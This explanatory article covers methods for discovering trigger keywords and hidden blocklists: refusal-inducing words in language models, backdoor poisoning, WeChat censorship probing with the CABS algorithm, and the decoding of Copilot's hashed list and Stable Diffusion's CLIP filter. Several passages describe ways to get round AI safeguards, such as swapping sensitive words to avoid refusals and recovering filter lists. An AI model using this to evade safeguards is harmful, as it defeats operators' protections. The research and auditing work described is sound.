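# Extracting trigger keywords from AI tools and searching with query vectors for inputs that produce harmful outputs

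## What trigger keywords are and what querying a system can reveal

A trigger keyword is a word, phrase or combination of words whose presence reliably changes what an AI system does. It may set off a filter, cause a refusal, activate a behaviour that someone planted during training, or produce a harmful answer. Companies seldom publish the keywords that affect their products, and often they don't know them all, because training creates some as a side effect. Outsiders and developers therefore look for keywords by querying the system. They send an input, record the output, change a word and send it again. Researchers have done this with chat services, code assistants, image generators and language models.

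### The layers of a deployed tool

In a typical commercial chatbot, an input filter checks the user's prompt before it reaches the language model, and an output filter checks the model's response before it reaches the user. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this arrangement for the OpenAI models sold through Azure, the company's cloud service. Classifiers (models trained to sort text into classes such as allowed and disallowed) grade both the prompt and the response for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a four-step scale from safe to high.

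Customers can add a blocklist of terms that the tool refuses to accept or output. Microsoft lets them switch it on separately for the input and output filters, and each entry can be an exact string or a pattern that covers several spellings. For agents, which are tools that carry out tasks with other software, Microsoft's guardrail system can also check what the model is about to send to an outside program and what that program returns.

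A keyword can act at any of these points. A word on an input blocklist stops the prompt before the model runs. In a classifier, a keyword raises a score that may cross the threshold for blocking. A word on an output blocklist matters only if it appears in the response. A keyword also changes the odds that the model itself refuses, even when the word is irrelevant to the request. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) appended one unrelated harm word, such as *bomb*, to 130 prompts that eight openly available models had all answered. Refusal rates rose in all eight models, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

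In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) placed Jev, a model that returns a probability of harm, around a small language model and counted the outcomes at each layer for 970 prompts, 720 of them labelled harmful. Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more, let through those below 0.3, and checked the response to anything in between. It stopped 662 prompts at the input and 13 responses at the output; the language model itself refused 15 prompts and answered 280. One harmless question, about choking an opponent in judo, scored 0.88, and the response scored 0.80. The tiered version blocked the response, whereas a simple input gate set at 0.5 would have blocked the question. In either case, the user gets no answer and, without further clues, cannot tell which layer was responsible.

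### Four things called triggers

The word "trigger" covers four different things in this field, and a search for one of them can easily turn up another.

A *blocked term* is an entry on a blocklist. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever the name David Mayer came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter on the output. The filtered names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which suggests that the filter was part of the consumer product rather than the model. OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer, saying that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

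A *refused topic* is a subject that the model itself declines to discuss, and refusal depends more on a question's meaning than on its exact wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) started from harmful requests, such as one for breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents. They had another model remove the harm, leaving questions such as how to get documents from an office filing cabinet legally. They then trained a version of the Llama 3 model to refuse the harmful originals, with ordinary answered questions mixed into the training. The model refused about 4% of the cleaned-up questions before training and 71% afterwards. It also refused 45% of loose paraphrases that left out details such as the cabinet, which a blocklist entry for "filing cabinet" would have missed.

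Training can also tie refusal to one word. In one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained a model on 256 harmful requests but included an explicit refusal statement only in the responses to the 51 or so requests that contained a chosen word, such as *money*. The model then complied less often with harmless questions containing that word, but handled other questions almost as before. The line between a topic and a keyword therefore depends partly on what the training data happened to contain.

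A *planted trigger* is a keyword that someone has trained a model to respond to with a hidden behaviour, also known as a backdoor. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute demonstrated this with a deliberately harmless behaviour, training models to write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. In models with 600 million parameters and models with 13 billion, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the phrase, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so inspecting random samples of the data would very probably miss them.

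The remaining case is an *ordinary input that happens to produce a harmful answer*. Nobody designed this kind of trigger, and it need not contain any unusual word. Google Research (2023) calls such queries implicitly adversarial. One example is a question about diet with pancreatic cancer. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google's search summaries wrongly told patients to avoid high-fat foods, advice that experts called dangerous. Search Engine Journal reported that Google disputed the investigation, saying that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the vast majority of its summaries are factual.

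The differences affect how to evaluate a search. A blocklist is finite, so if the full list later becomes available, a searcher can calculate recall, the share of items on the list that the search found. There is no complete list of the ordinary questions that a model answers badly, so a searcher who has found fifty of them cannot tell how many remain.

### What a searcher observes

A query can end in a block, a refusal or an answer, and some systems also return a score. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusal, where the tool returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusal, where the model declines in words. Users can often tell which has occurred. According to Microsoft, a blocked prompt on Azure produces an error code, while a response cut by the output filter is labeled as such. If the filter is down, the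 request goes through unfiltered, and the returned data includes a note saying so. A searcher who overlooks the note will record a normally blocked term as allowed.

Refusals in words are harder to count. Researchers commonly look for stock phrases of apology, and Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 14 such patterns. Their detector mistook a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties for a refusal. An answer also doesn't prove harm. One of the two researchers read 40 responses to prompts labelled harmful that the detector had recorded as answered, and found that six were safe.

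A searcher learns much more from a score than from whether a prompt was blocked. With a threshold of 0.5, prompts that score 0.41 and 0.01 both pass, and without the scores the searcher can't tell which was closer to being blocked. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes an option that returns the severity level in each category, for both prompt and response, even when nothing is blocked. A searcher can then change one word at a time and see whether the level is different.

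A language model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, so Zhang and colleagues drew at least ten answers to each prompt and compared refusal rates with and without the added word. In other tests they paired each harm word with a neutral word of the same length (*bomb* with *garden*), because any word added to the end of a prompt might have some effect. These repeats and controls use up the query budget, the number of inputs a searcher can send. Which search methods are practical depends on that budget.

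### Black-box and white-box access

A tester with black-box access can send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places a range of grey-box arrangements in between, in which the tester gets some internal information, such as next-word probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts classifier responses as grey-box information, and by that standard even ordinary Azure customers get a little of it from the severity levels.

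*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes who typically has each level of access. The model's owner has white-box access, a company that deploys someone else's model has the logs and instructions around it, and a regulator who arrives after an incident has only inputs and outputs. Outside auditors often have only inputs and outputs too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers decide whether to grant even that.

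Casper and colleagues object to relying on black-box tests for two reasons that matter for keywords. Testers cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. They can also try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they tend to miss rare failures and planted triggers. Comparing two ways of accessing the same model partly answers the first objection, as the ChatGPT name filter showed. The second objection follows from the number of possible inputs. The 71,583 words that Zhang and colleagues examined form about 2.6 billion pairs.

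White-box access let them test all 71,583 single words. They appended each word to 48 harmless prompts and read one number from the model's internal state just before the reply would begin, without generating the reply. This took about 3.4 million readings, whereas drawing ten replies each time would have required 34 million replies. To check the shortcut, they tested 40 words from across the ranking on new prompts. For the model they had used to develop the method, the rank correlation between the internal number and the actual change in refusal was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical order. The rankings of the other seven models agreed only partly with that model's, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.76. A list of sensitive words from an open model is therefore at best a rough guide to which words a closed model is sensitive to.

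Critics of black-box testing can understate its strengths. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that repeated querying is easy and that its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Measurements of a model's internals still have to be checked against its behavior.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Trying words in alphabetical order wastes queries. After finding one trigger, a searcher would like to try words with similar meanings next, and a computer can measure that similarity using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, produced by a model trained to give similar content similar numbers. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point.

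Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose a toy model with two numbers per text gives "open the filing cabinet" the vector (3, 4), "take papers from the office drawer" (4, 3), and "bake a loaf of bread" (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The cosine similarity of the cabinet and drawer texts is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96, so their vectors point in nearly the same direction. For the cabinet and bread texts it is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0, so their vectors are at right angles and the texts are unrelated in this model. A vector of (−3, −4) points the opposite way from the cabinet vector and would score −1 against it. Length doesn't affect the score, so (6, 8), which is twice as long as (3, 4), scores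 1 against it. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the formula is the same.

### Query vectors

A query vector is a vector used as a probe, and the term covers two practices that demand different access.

One method is to turn a candidate input into an embedding and compare it with others. Xue and colleagues did this with the cleaned-up questions described above. For each harmless test query, they found the most similar known refusal trigger, using cosine similarity between the model's internal representations. The queries that the model refused were closer to the known triggers than the queries it answered. A searcher can use such a ranking to decide what to send next, though the system still receives ordinary text. Someone with black-box access can't see the internal representations but can substitute a public embedding model, which may measure similarity differently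 from the target. Comparison also helps when an operator has stored its blocked words only in encoded form, because a searcher can run a dictionary attack, encoding many candidate words and checking which one matches.

The other practice is to feed numbers directly into the model without corresponding text. Zhang and colleagues measured how a harm word shifts the model's internal state relative to a matched neutral word, and averaged the shift over many prompts and words. They then added 1.5 times that average to the state while the model processed a prompt with no harm word inserted. The refusal rate rose by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas random vectors of equal length changed it by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that the direction of the average shift causes refusals and does not merely accompany them. The method requires white-box access or an interface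 that accepts vectors. Unlike comparison, it can also use a vector that corresponds to nothing a user could type, so a harmful output obtained this way proves that the model can produce it, but not that any prompt would elicit it.

### Who searches

Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers who test their own products, recommends starting from the product's written policies, creating a few dozen test queries for each category, and expanding the set automatically. Classifiers and human raters then label the outputs, and the results can inform filters and blocklists. Since existing safety features will probably catch very toxic language, the guide advises including queries that look innocent.

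Outside auditors and journalists do much the same with less access. The Guardian ran health searches and showed the summaries to charities and medical experts. Censorship researchers try to learn what a platform keeps its users from saying, usually without the operator's cooperation. Ordinary users also investigate, and some pooled the names that stopped ChatGPT on Reddit and social media. People who want to misuse a system look for words to avoid or for inputs that produce forbidden material.

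The same method serves all of them because it shows which inputs change the system's behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the most sensitive word in a prompt with a synonym chosen using their ranking, models answered both harmless and harmful prompts more often. The ranking can therefore help a developer correct needless refusals or an attacker reword a request.

Researchers who publish such findings have to judge whether they help attackers or defenders more. Anthropic concluded that its poisoning study helped defenders more. An attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. The attacker's main difficulty had also always been getting documents into the training set, rather than working out how many to write.

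## Finding censored words on WeChat by splitting messages

WeChat, the most popular chat app in China, is a useful case even though it isn't an AI tool, because testers can see only whether a message arrives, with no score or explanation. Researchers have still recovered nearly two thousand censored keyword combinations from it. Their method works on any filter that consistently compares text with a blocklist, and a tester can estimate in advance how many messages it will take.

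### Sample testing

Some chat apps store their blocklist inside the app, where researchers can extract all of it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, keeps the list on its own servers. *One App, Two Systems* (2016), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, therefore used sample testing, sending text that might contain blocked words and recording what arrived. WeChat had stopped warning users about blocked messages, so the testers also needed a receiving account to see which ones got through.

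The researchers began with 26,821 keywords from the blocklists of other apps. They pasted a few hundred into one group-chat message and, if WeChat blocked it, tested half of the list at a time to find the blocked keyword. They soon found that WeChat blocked some messages even though it allowed each of their keywords separately. In one example, the writer had a birthday on June 4 (the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown), was a student and was reading a book about democracy movements. WeChat blocked the message because it combined those three terms.

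Citizen Lab's *Managing the Message* (2017) calls such a rule a keyword combination. A combination has one or more components, and the filter blocks any message that contains all of them, even if they are far apart. This lets a censor block words in a sensitive context without blocking each word in ordinary use.

Combinations make testing harder. The 26,821 keywords form about 360 million pairs, far too many to send. Simple halving also fails when the components fall in different halves of a message, because both halves then get through. Users run into the same effect. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, summarises a case from *Precarious But Active* (2026), a study of Chinese fan communities, in which a platform blocked a 4,000-word work and then both halves of it, but accepted the same text in three parts. The study participant suspected the algorithm had learned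 to recognise the work. A combination filter could produce the same result without learning anything if each half contained a complete combination and the cuts into thirds separated the components.

The Toronto researchers used news articles, which tend to contain combinations of words that a censor might object to. For the 2017 report they sent articles about that year's Communist Party Congress to a group chat with three accounts, one of them registered to a mainland Chinese phone number. If that account didn't receive the text, they cut the article down to the fewest words and characters that WeChat still blocked.

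Sample testing can only find keywords that occur in the sample. Between July 2016 and August 2017, the team found 51 blocked keywords about the Congress. In roughly a month from late September 2017, they found 194 using articles tagged as about the event. They attribute the increase partly to the better sample, though WeChat may also have been blocking more as the Congress approached. Since nobody outside Tencent has the full list, they could not calculate recall.

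### Finding a two-part combination step by step

Cutting down an article by trial and error takes many messages. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) proposed a faster algorithm called component-aware binary splitting (CABS). It finds where one component begins, then where it ends, and repeats this for the next component.

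Suppose a filter blocks any message containing both *cat* and *big*, and it has just blocked a tester's message, "my cat saw no big fox". Written without spaces, as in Chinese, the message is mycatsawnobigfox, which has 16 characters. The tester doesn't know which parts triggered the block. The table shows every further test. A hyphen separates pieces of text so that they can't accidentally form a keyword.

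| Test | Text sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobigfox | passed |
| 2 | tsawnobigfox | passed |
| 3 | catsawnobigfox | blocked |
| 4 | atsawnobigfox | passed |
| 5 | c-atsawnobigfox | passed |
| 6 | ca-atsawnobigfox | passed |
| 7 | cat-atsawnobigfox | blocked |
| 8 | cat | passed |
| 9 | cat-obigfox | blocked |
| 10 | cat-gfox | passed |
| 11 | cat-bigfox | blocked |
| 12 | cat-igfox | passed |
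| 13 | cat-b-igfox | passed |
| 14 | cat-bi-igfox | passed |
| 15 | cat-big-igfox | blocked |
| 16 | cat-big | blocked |

Tests 1 to 4 cut text from the front. The filter blocks what remains as long as both components are whole, but the text passes once the cut removes the *c* of *cat*, and it still passes after any longer cut. The result therefore changes at a single point, which the tester can find by binary search. The text passes with eight characters removed (test 1) and with four removed (test 2), is blocked with two removed (test 3), and passes with three removed (test 4). Removing the third character changes the result, so the first component must begin there.

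Tests 5 to 7 find where the component ends. The tester sends a growing piece from that starting point, followed by the rest of the message without its first letter. The rest still contains *big* but not *cat*, so the filter blocks the text only once the growing piece spells *cat*. In test 8, *cat* passes by itself, so there must be another component.

The tester now keeps *cat* in every message and repeats the search on the remaining 13 characters. Tests 9 to 12 find the start of *big* and tests 13 to 15 find its end. Test 16 confirms that the two words are enough to trigger the filter. The search takes 16 tests, or 17 including the original message.

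These steps come from a closely related algorithm in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China* (Knockel and Ruan, 2021). CABS is that algorithm with its response to each result reversed. The researchers' public code, Citizen Lab's *censored keyword isolation*, needs only a function that returns true or false for a given text. If a message contains several blocked combinations, the standard version returns the one whose first component starts furthest to the right. The code also has variants for filters that require the components in a particular order.

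### Why halving saves so many messages

CABS saves no tests on a message this short, since deleting each of the 16 characters in turn would also take 16 tests. It saves more as messages get longer. Each test in a search by halving removes about half of the possible starting points, so 16 possibilities fall to 8, 4, 2 and 1 in four tests. Searching *n* characters this way takes about log2 *n* tests, which is the number of times *n* must be halved to reach 1, so doubling the message adds one test to each search. If *cat* and *big* were in a message of 1,024 characters, finding each starting point would take at most 10 tests. The other steps would still take eight, for a total of at most 28, compared with 1,024 for deleting every character in turn.

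The difference is even larger for QQMail, Tencent's email service, which Knockel and Ruan tested with messages of up to 102,400 bytes, or roughly 34,000 Chinese characters at three bytes each. They sent one message every 30 seconds to avoid a temporary ban. At that rate, finding one starting point by halving takes 16 tests and eight minutes, while deleting each character in turn would take almost 12 days.

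Because *t* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^*t* possibilities, a method that always identifies the right one among *N* candidates needs at least log2 *N* answers in the worst case. There are 3,060 ways to pick two separate pieces from a 16-character message. Eleven answers can distinguish only 2,048 possibilities, so no method can guarantee success in fewer than twelve tests. CABS took 16 in the example, partly because it doesn't know in advance how many components there are, and partly because it finds the end of each component one character at a time, which takes more tests for long phrases than for short keywords.

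Xiong and Knockel borrowed from group testing, a branch of mathematics that began in 1943 with a proposal to pool blood samples from American recruits and test them for syphilis together. If a pool tested negative, everyone in it was clear. When each blocked item triggers the filter on its own, finding *k* such items among *p* takes about *k* log2(*p*/*k*) tests, according to *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018), if *k* is small compared with *p* and the test results are reliable. If 20 of the 26,821 keywords were blocked on their own, that would be about 208 tests. Combinations don't fit this model directly, because a message can contain one component and still pass. CABS avoids this problem by keeping the other components in the message while it looks for one boundary.

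### The evaluation and the earlier method's errors

CABS needed on average 10.3% as many messages as the earlier algorithm. Lantern's machine-written summary of the paper gives averages of 35.47 messages per news article for CABS and 342.72 for the earlier algorithm. The dataset contained 5,521 articles and yielded 1,956 combinations between September 2017 and October 2018. At those averages, isolating one combination in each of 5,521 blocked articles would take about 196,000 messages with CABS and 1.9 million with the earlier algorithm. Sending fewer messages mattered because WeChat banned test accounts and new ones required real phone numbers.

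The earlier algorithm also gave wrong results in 44% of test cases, according to the same summary. Most of the errors came from components that appeared more than once. The algorithm removed each piece of text in turn, checked whether the message got through, and then put the piece back. Suppose the blocked combination is still *cat* and *big*, and the message mentions the cat twice. Removing either mention leaves the other, so the filter still blocks the message, and the algorithm reports only *big*, which is harmless by itself. CABS avoids this error because it doesn't restore the text it cuts from the front, so once the first *cat* is gone, the filter blocks the message only if the second remains.

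Every algorithm in the evaluation except CABS also mishandled components that share a character. Suppose a filter blocks messages containing both *cat* and *table*, and a message contains the invented word *catable*. WeChat's filter counts both components as present, even though they share the *t*. A search that continues from the end of *cat* has only *able* left to check, so it misses *table*. CABS continues from one character after the start of *cat*, at *atable*, which still contains *table*.

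A wrong combination can waste messages and mislead readers about what a censor objects to. In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) found that Baidu's online translator censored a South Korean actor's name because one character in it, which people also use to mock Xi Jinping, was enough to trigger the filter.

### Terms that switch censorship off

The halving search assumes that adding text never unblocks a message. If that is true, cutting text never causes a message to be blocked, so the result changes at only one point. The assumption failed on QQMail, where adding text could unblock a message.

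To test Tencent's email filter without delivering an email to anyone, Knockel and Ruan connected directly to the company's incoming mail server and sent messages to an address that didn't exist. If the text was acceptable, the server replied that the mailbox was unavailable. If not, it replied that it had denied the content. They found 173 blocked combinations and 43 combinations that switched off the blocking of particular other ones. A blocked combination could have anywhere from zero to 38 of these exceptions.

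The invented message shows how such exceptions cause errors in CABS. Suppose the filter still blocks *cat* with *big*, but also blocks *fox* unless the message contains *no*. The first eight tests give the same results as before, and the tester records *cat* as a component. Test 9 then cuts the *n* from *no*, which activates the rule against *fox*. The search moves right and returns *cat* and *fox*. *Fox* alone would have been enough, but sending the pair again won't reveal the mistake because the filter does block it.

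To fix this, Knockel and Ruan reran CABS on its own output until the output stopped changing. A second run on *cat-fox* removes *cat* and returns *fox*, because the filter still blocks the remaining text. The extra runs add little work because the text is already very short. The researchers also checked their rules by exchanging 80 emails between ordinary Gmail and QQMail accounts, and the filter treated all 80 as predicted.

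They couldn't explain the exceptions. Some were web addresses of link-shortening services, while others were as politically sensitive as the text they unblocked. A spam filter may have interfered with the censorship filter, but then it is unclear why each blocked combination had its own set of exceptions. The filter also stopped censoring mail between a QQMail user and an outside address once the user had written to that address. The same message could therefore pass or fail depending on who sent it, so testers have to keep the accounts and their history constant as well as the text.

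### What changes with AI tools

Keyword testing has since reached a much larger scale. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found over 60,000 censorship rules on eight search platforms available in China. Ruo and colleagues ran the order-sensitive version of CABS on five online translators, which are closer to AI tools, and found 11,634 rules. Most of the translators deleted sensitive text without saying so, so the researchers added a line of digits to each test, which the translators would reproduce unchanged. If the digits appeared and the test text didn't, the researchers knew the cause was censorship and not a lost connection.

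Most of the rules they recovered were short and easy to understand. Some from Youdao, one of the Chinese services, were strange, including one that required the same character six times along with several other characters. Ruo and colleagues suspect that Youdao also uses a classifier. CABS still returns an answer if the filter is a classifier, because it keeps cutting as long as the text remains blocked. The answer is then a fragment of one message that the classifier happened to block, and it may not match an entry on any list. The researchers could not tell which of Youdao's rules were real keywords and which were such fragments.

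If a filter judges meaning, adding text may also unblock a message. The word *shoot* may look violent in a short message and harmless once the writer mentions a camera. A keyword filter treats *cat-obigfox* like a normal sentence with the same words, but a classifier or language model may react to the broken text. The replies are also harder to sort, because a model may answer but silently leave something out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls this soft censorship and separates it from hard censorship, such as an explicit refusal. A tester who counts only refusals would record soft censorship as a pass.

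Because a language model's answers vary, some results will also be wrong. Ordinary halving can't recover from a wrong result, because it discards the half of the text that contains the keyword. If 5% of results were wrong at random, a search of 35 messages would have a 17% chance of getting every result right. Even a simple blocklist can be inconsistent. When Ruo and colleagues retested Tencent's translator, 4% to 5% of the rules no longer triggered anything, perhaps because Tencent had changed its list or ran different lists on different servers.

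Random errors raise the minimum number of tests, and *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) gives the amount. If each result is wrong with probability *q*, the minimum for reliable answers has to be divided by 1 − H(*q*), where

H(*q*) = −*q* log2 *q* − (1 − *q*) log2(1 − *q*)

An error rate of 11% doubles the minimum number of tests, and 25% multiplies it by 5.3. At 50% the results are random, so no number of tests is enough. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) develops search methods that tolerate some wrong answers. A simpler approach is to send each text several times and use the majority result.

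Repetition helps only if the errors are independent. A classifier may misjudge a particular fragment the same way every time, in which case resending it won't reveal the mistake. A tester can check for this by sending several unrelated, natural sentences with and without the suspected keyword. If the keyword is on a blocklist, every sentence containing it should be blocked, unless the filter has exceptions like QQMail's.

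## Decoding the hidden blocklists of GitHub Copilot and Stable Diffusion

Tencent kept WeChat's blocklist on its own servers, so testers had to send a message for every guess. Two AI tools released in 2021 and 2022 came with their blocklists inside the software, in encoded form. They were GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions. Anyone with a copy could test as many guesses as they liked on their own computer, and the company could not detect the search or ban them for it.

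Researchers used a dictionary attack on both lists, comparing encoded guesses with the stored entries. Copilot's developers encoded each term as a short number, while Stable Diffusion's used embeddings. The type of encoding affected how much a searcher could learn from a wrong guess.

### Copilot's 1,170 hashes

*Banned*, a short account from New York University, describes a list of 1,170 terms that came with Copilot. Copilot would not respond to text containing any of these terms or suggest code containing them. GitHub had stored the terms as hashes. A hash function turns text into a number of fixed size, and the same text always gives the same number. A filter can therefore hash each word a programmer types and check whether the result is on the list, even though the list contains no readable words.

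Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found the list. *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021) includes a working copy of the hash function. The function starts from a fixed number. For each character in turn, it multiplies the running total by 33 and uses the character's code to flip some of the last binary digits (bits). It keeps only 32 bits, written as eight hexadecimal characters. For example, the word *copilot* becomes e2ff5182.

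A smaller version of the function is easy to work out by hand. Start at 5. For each letter, multiply by 33, add the letter's place in the alphabet and keep only the last two digits. For *cat*, the steps are:

- c: 5 × 33 + 3 = 168, which leaves 68
- a: 68 × 33 + 1 = 2,245, which leaves 45
- t: 45 × 33 + 20 = 1,505, which leaves 05

A blocklist containing *cat* would store only 05. To find out what 05 stands for, a searcher puts guesses through the same steps. *Dog* gives 43, so it isn't the blocked word, but *cat* gives 05, so it may be.

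Dolan-Gavitt's code adds Copilot's hash function to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program that can hash a long list of candidate words and report any matches. Password systems usually add a salt, a random string that differs for each entry, so a searcher has to hash each guess again for every entry. Copilot's hashes had no salt, so one calculation tested a guess against all 1,170 entries.

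A password cracker named Gosney told The Markup that the technical part of the work is simple, since it consists of applying the same hash function to guesses. The skill lies in predicting what people choose. That is easier for a blocklist than for passwords, because the list's purpose suggests where to start and public collections of offensive words exist.

### Why short hashes give false matches

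In the small example, *tag* also gives 05, so a searcher who tried it first might have stopped there, with the wrong word. Such collisions are unavoidable because the 17,576 three-letter strings share only 100 two-digit results, an average of about 176 strings per result.

Copilot's 32 bits allow 2^32 results, or about 4.3 billion. That is plenty for short words, but the number of possible strings grows 26-fold with every added letter. Dividing the number of strings by the number of results gives the average number of matches per hash:

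| Letters | Possible strings | Average matches per hash |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.9 million | 0.003 |
| 6 | 309 million | 0.07 |
| 7 | 8.0 billion | 1.9 |
| 8 | 209 billion | 49 |
| 11 | 3.7 quadrillion | 855,000 |

A searcher who tries every seven-letter string against all 1,170 hashes should therefore expect about 2,200 matches, more than there are entries on the list. Most would be meaningless strings of letters.

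A dictionary attack largely avoids this problem because it tests so few strings. If the function spreads words evenly over the possible results, testing 10,000 ordinary words against 1,170 hashes should produce about 0.003 false matches, so any match is almost certainly real. Phrases are harder because the same 10,000 words form 100 million two-word phrases. Testing those should produce about 27 false matches, some of which might look plausible.

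Dolan-Gavitt also posted a program, under the username moyix, to find words that a dictionary might miss. It uses a graphics processor to try every 11-letter string against one hash. A commenter on the page then reported a meet-in-the-middle method that took about a minute on an ordinary processor. The method works because each step of Copilot's hash function can run in reverse.

The searcher can split the 11 letters into the first five and the last six, then run the function forward through all 11.9 million possible beginnings and backward from the hash through all 309 million possible endings. If a beginning and an ending arrive at the same intermediate number, they form a matching string. This covers 3.7 quadrillion strings in about 320 million calculations. It doesn't reduce the number of matches, so someone still has to pick the likely word from hundreds of thousands of them.

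Testing the candidates on Copilot wouldn't show which word is on the list either, because a filter that stores only hashes treats all strings with the same hash alike. In the small example, it would block both *cat* and *tag*. The searcher has to judge which word a developer would have wanted to block. These collisions rarely affect users, since the chance that an unrelated string matches one of the 1,170 entries is about one in 3.7 million.

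### Political words on Copilot's list

Besides slurs and obscenities, the decoded list included ordinary political words, according to NYU, such as the names of mainstream ideologies and of both sides in a long-running conflict. Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries seemed intended more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text. He doubted that regulation was the direct cause and suggested that companies worried an example of their AI misbehaving would be widely shared.

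A word that might embarrass a company in a suggested comment can be routine in a program. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's site, users complained that the assistant stopped working on files that contained common demographic terms. One worked in the fashion industry, where software has to sort products by age and gender. Another reported the behaviour as a bug because GitHub hadn't documented it. These complaints don't prove that the 2021 list was responsible, but they show how hidden keywords make it hard for users to tell a deliberate block from a software fault.

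### Stable Diffusion's 17 vectors

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. The developers had added a safety filter to its code only three days earlier, without documenting how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the filter's rules from the code and then decoded its hidden blocklist in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. Red-teaming means testing a system by looking for inputs that make it fail.

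The filter checks the finished image and ignores the prompt. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions so that a picture and a text describing it get similar embeddings. CLIP turns each new image into a vector of 768 numbers. The filter compares this vector with 17 stored vectors, each of which is the embedding of a short text naming something the developers wanted to block. Every stored vector has its own threshold, and the filter blocks the image if, for any of the 17,

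cos(image, concept) > threshold

The thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22. Cosine similarity can reach 1, but in CLIP it is usually fairly low even between a picture and a caption that fits it well.

Three more vectors, which represent depictions of children, can make the filter stricter. Each has its own threshold, and if an image exceeds any of them, the filter lowers all 17 main thresholds by 0.01. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19 normally passes. If it also exceeds one of the three extra thresholds, the concept's threshold falls to 0.18 and the filter blocks the image. The paper's pseudocode reverses this adjustment, but its text and the code that Boykis reproduces in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* both describe a stricter filter. When the filter blocks an image, the user gets a black picture and a suggestion to try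 again.

The developers published the vectors and thresholds but not the texts that the vectors encoded. To decode them, Rando and colleagues needed the exact version of CLIP that had produced them, because another version would give different vectors for the same text. The documentation didn't name the version, but they found it in proposed code changes that the developers hadn't yet merged.

They then built a dictionary from public lists: the 10,000 most common English words, two collections of offensive words, a list of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. They computed the embedding of each entry and compared it with the stored vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the hidden text. The run took about a minute on a rented GPU.

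For each vector without an exact match, the researchers recorded the ten closest words and used them to guess longer phrases. They recovered 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly, and two of the three extra ones. Their best guesses for the other three had similarities of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95.

After the researchers released the paper, someone pointed them to a plain list in a little-known repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that assembled Stable Diffusion's training data. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the three missing phrases. It also contained five extra concepts where Stable Diffusion used three, and they couldn't explain the difference.

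The searchers had recovered 17 of 20 entries exactly, a recall of 85%. The WeChat researchers could not measure their recall. The searchers could do so without the LAION list, because an encoded list still shows how many entries it has. The length of Copilot's list was visible in the same way, although a false match could make a searcher's count of decoded terms too high.

### What a wrong guess teaches the searcher

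A searcher can check whether a guess matches one of Copilot's hashes, but not whether it is close in meaning to a blocked word, because words with similar meanings get unrelated hashes. The hashes do reveal a little about spelling, since words that differ only in their last letter get hashes that differ only in the last few bits. That can help a searcher who already has most of a word, but it doesn't reveal what the word is about.

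Embeddings give such clues because CLIP places texts with related meanings near each other. Suppose a list contains the phrase "garden party" and the searcher has a dictionary of single words. In a toy model with two numbers per text, *garden* is (1, 0), *party* is (0, 1), "garden party" is (1, 1) and *carburettor* is (1, −1). *Garden* and *party* each have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to the hidden phrase, while *carburettor* has a similarity of 0. The searcher can then try the two promising words together. If the list had used hashes, none of the three words would have matched.

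This saves much of the work of finding phrases. Ten thousand words form 100 million ordered pairs, and computing embeddings for all of them at 10,000 a minute would take about a week. If the searcher keeps only the ten words closest to each vector, there are 90 ordered pairs of different words to try per vector, which takes about a second. The shortcut fails if one of the right words isn't among the ten, but Rando and colleagues recovered several phrases by starting from the closest single words.

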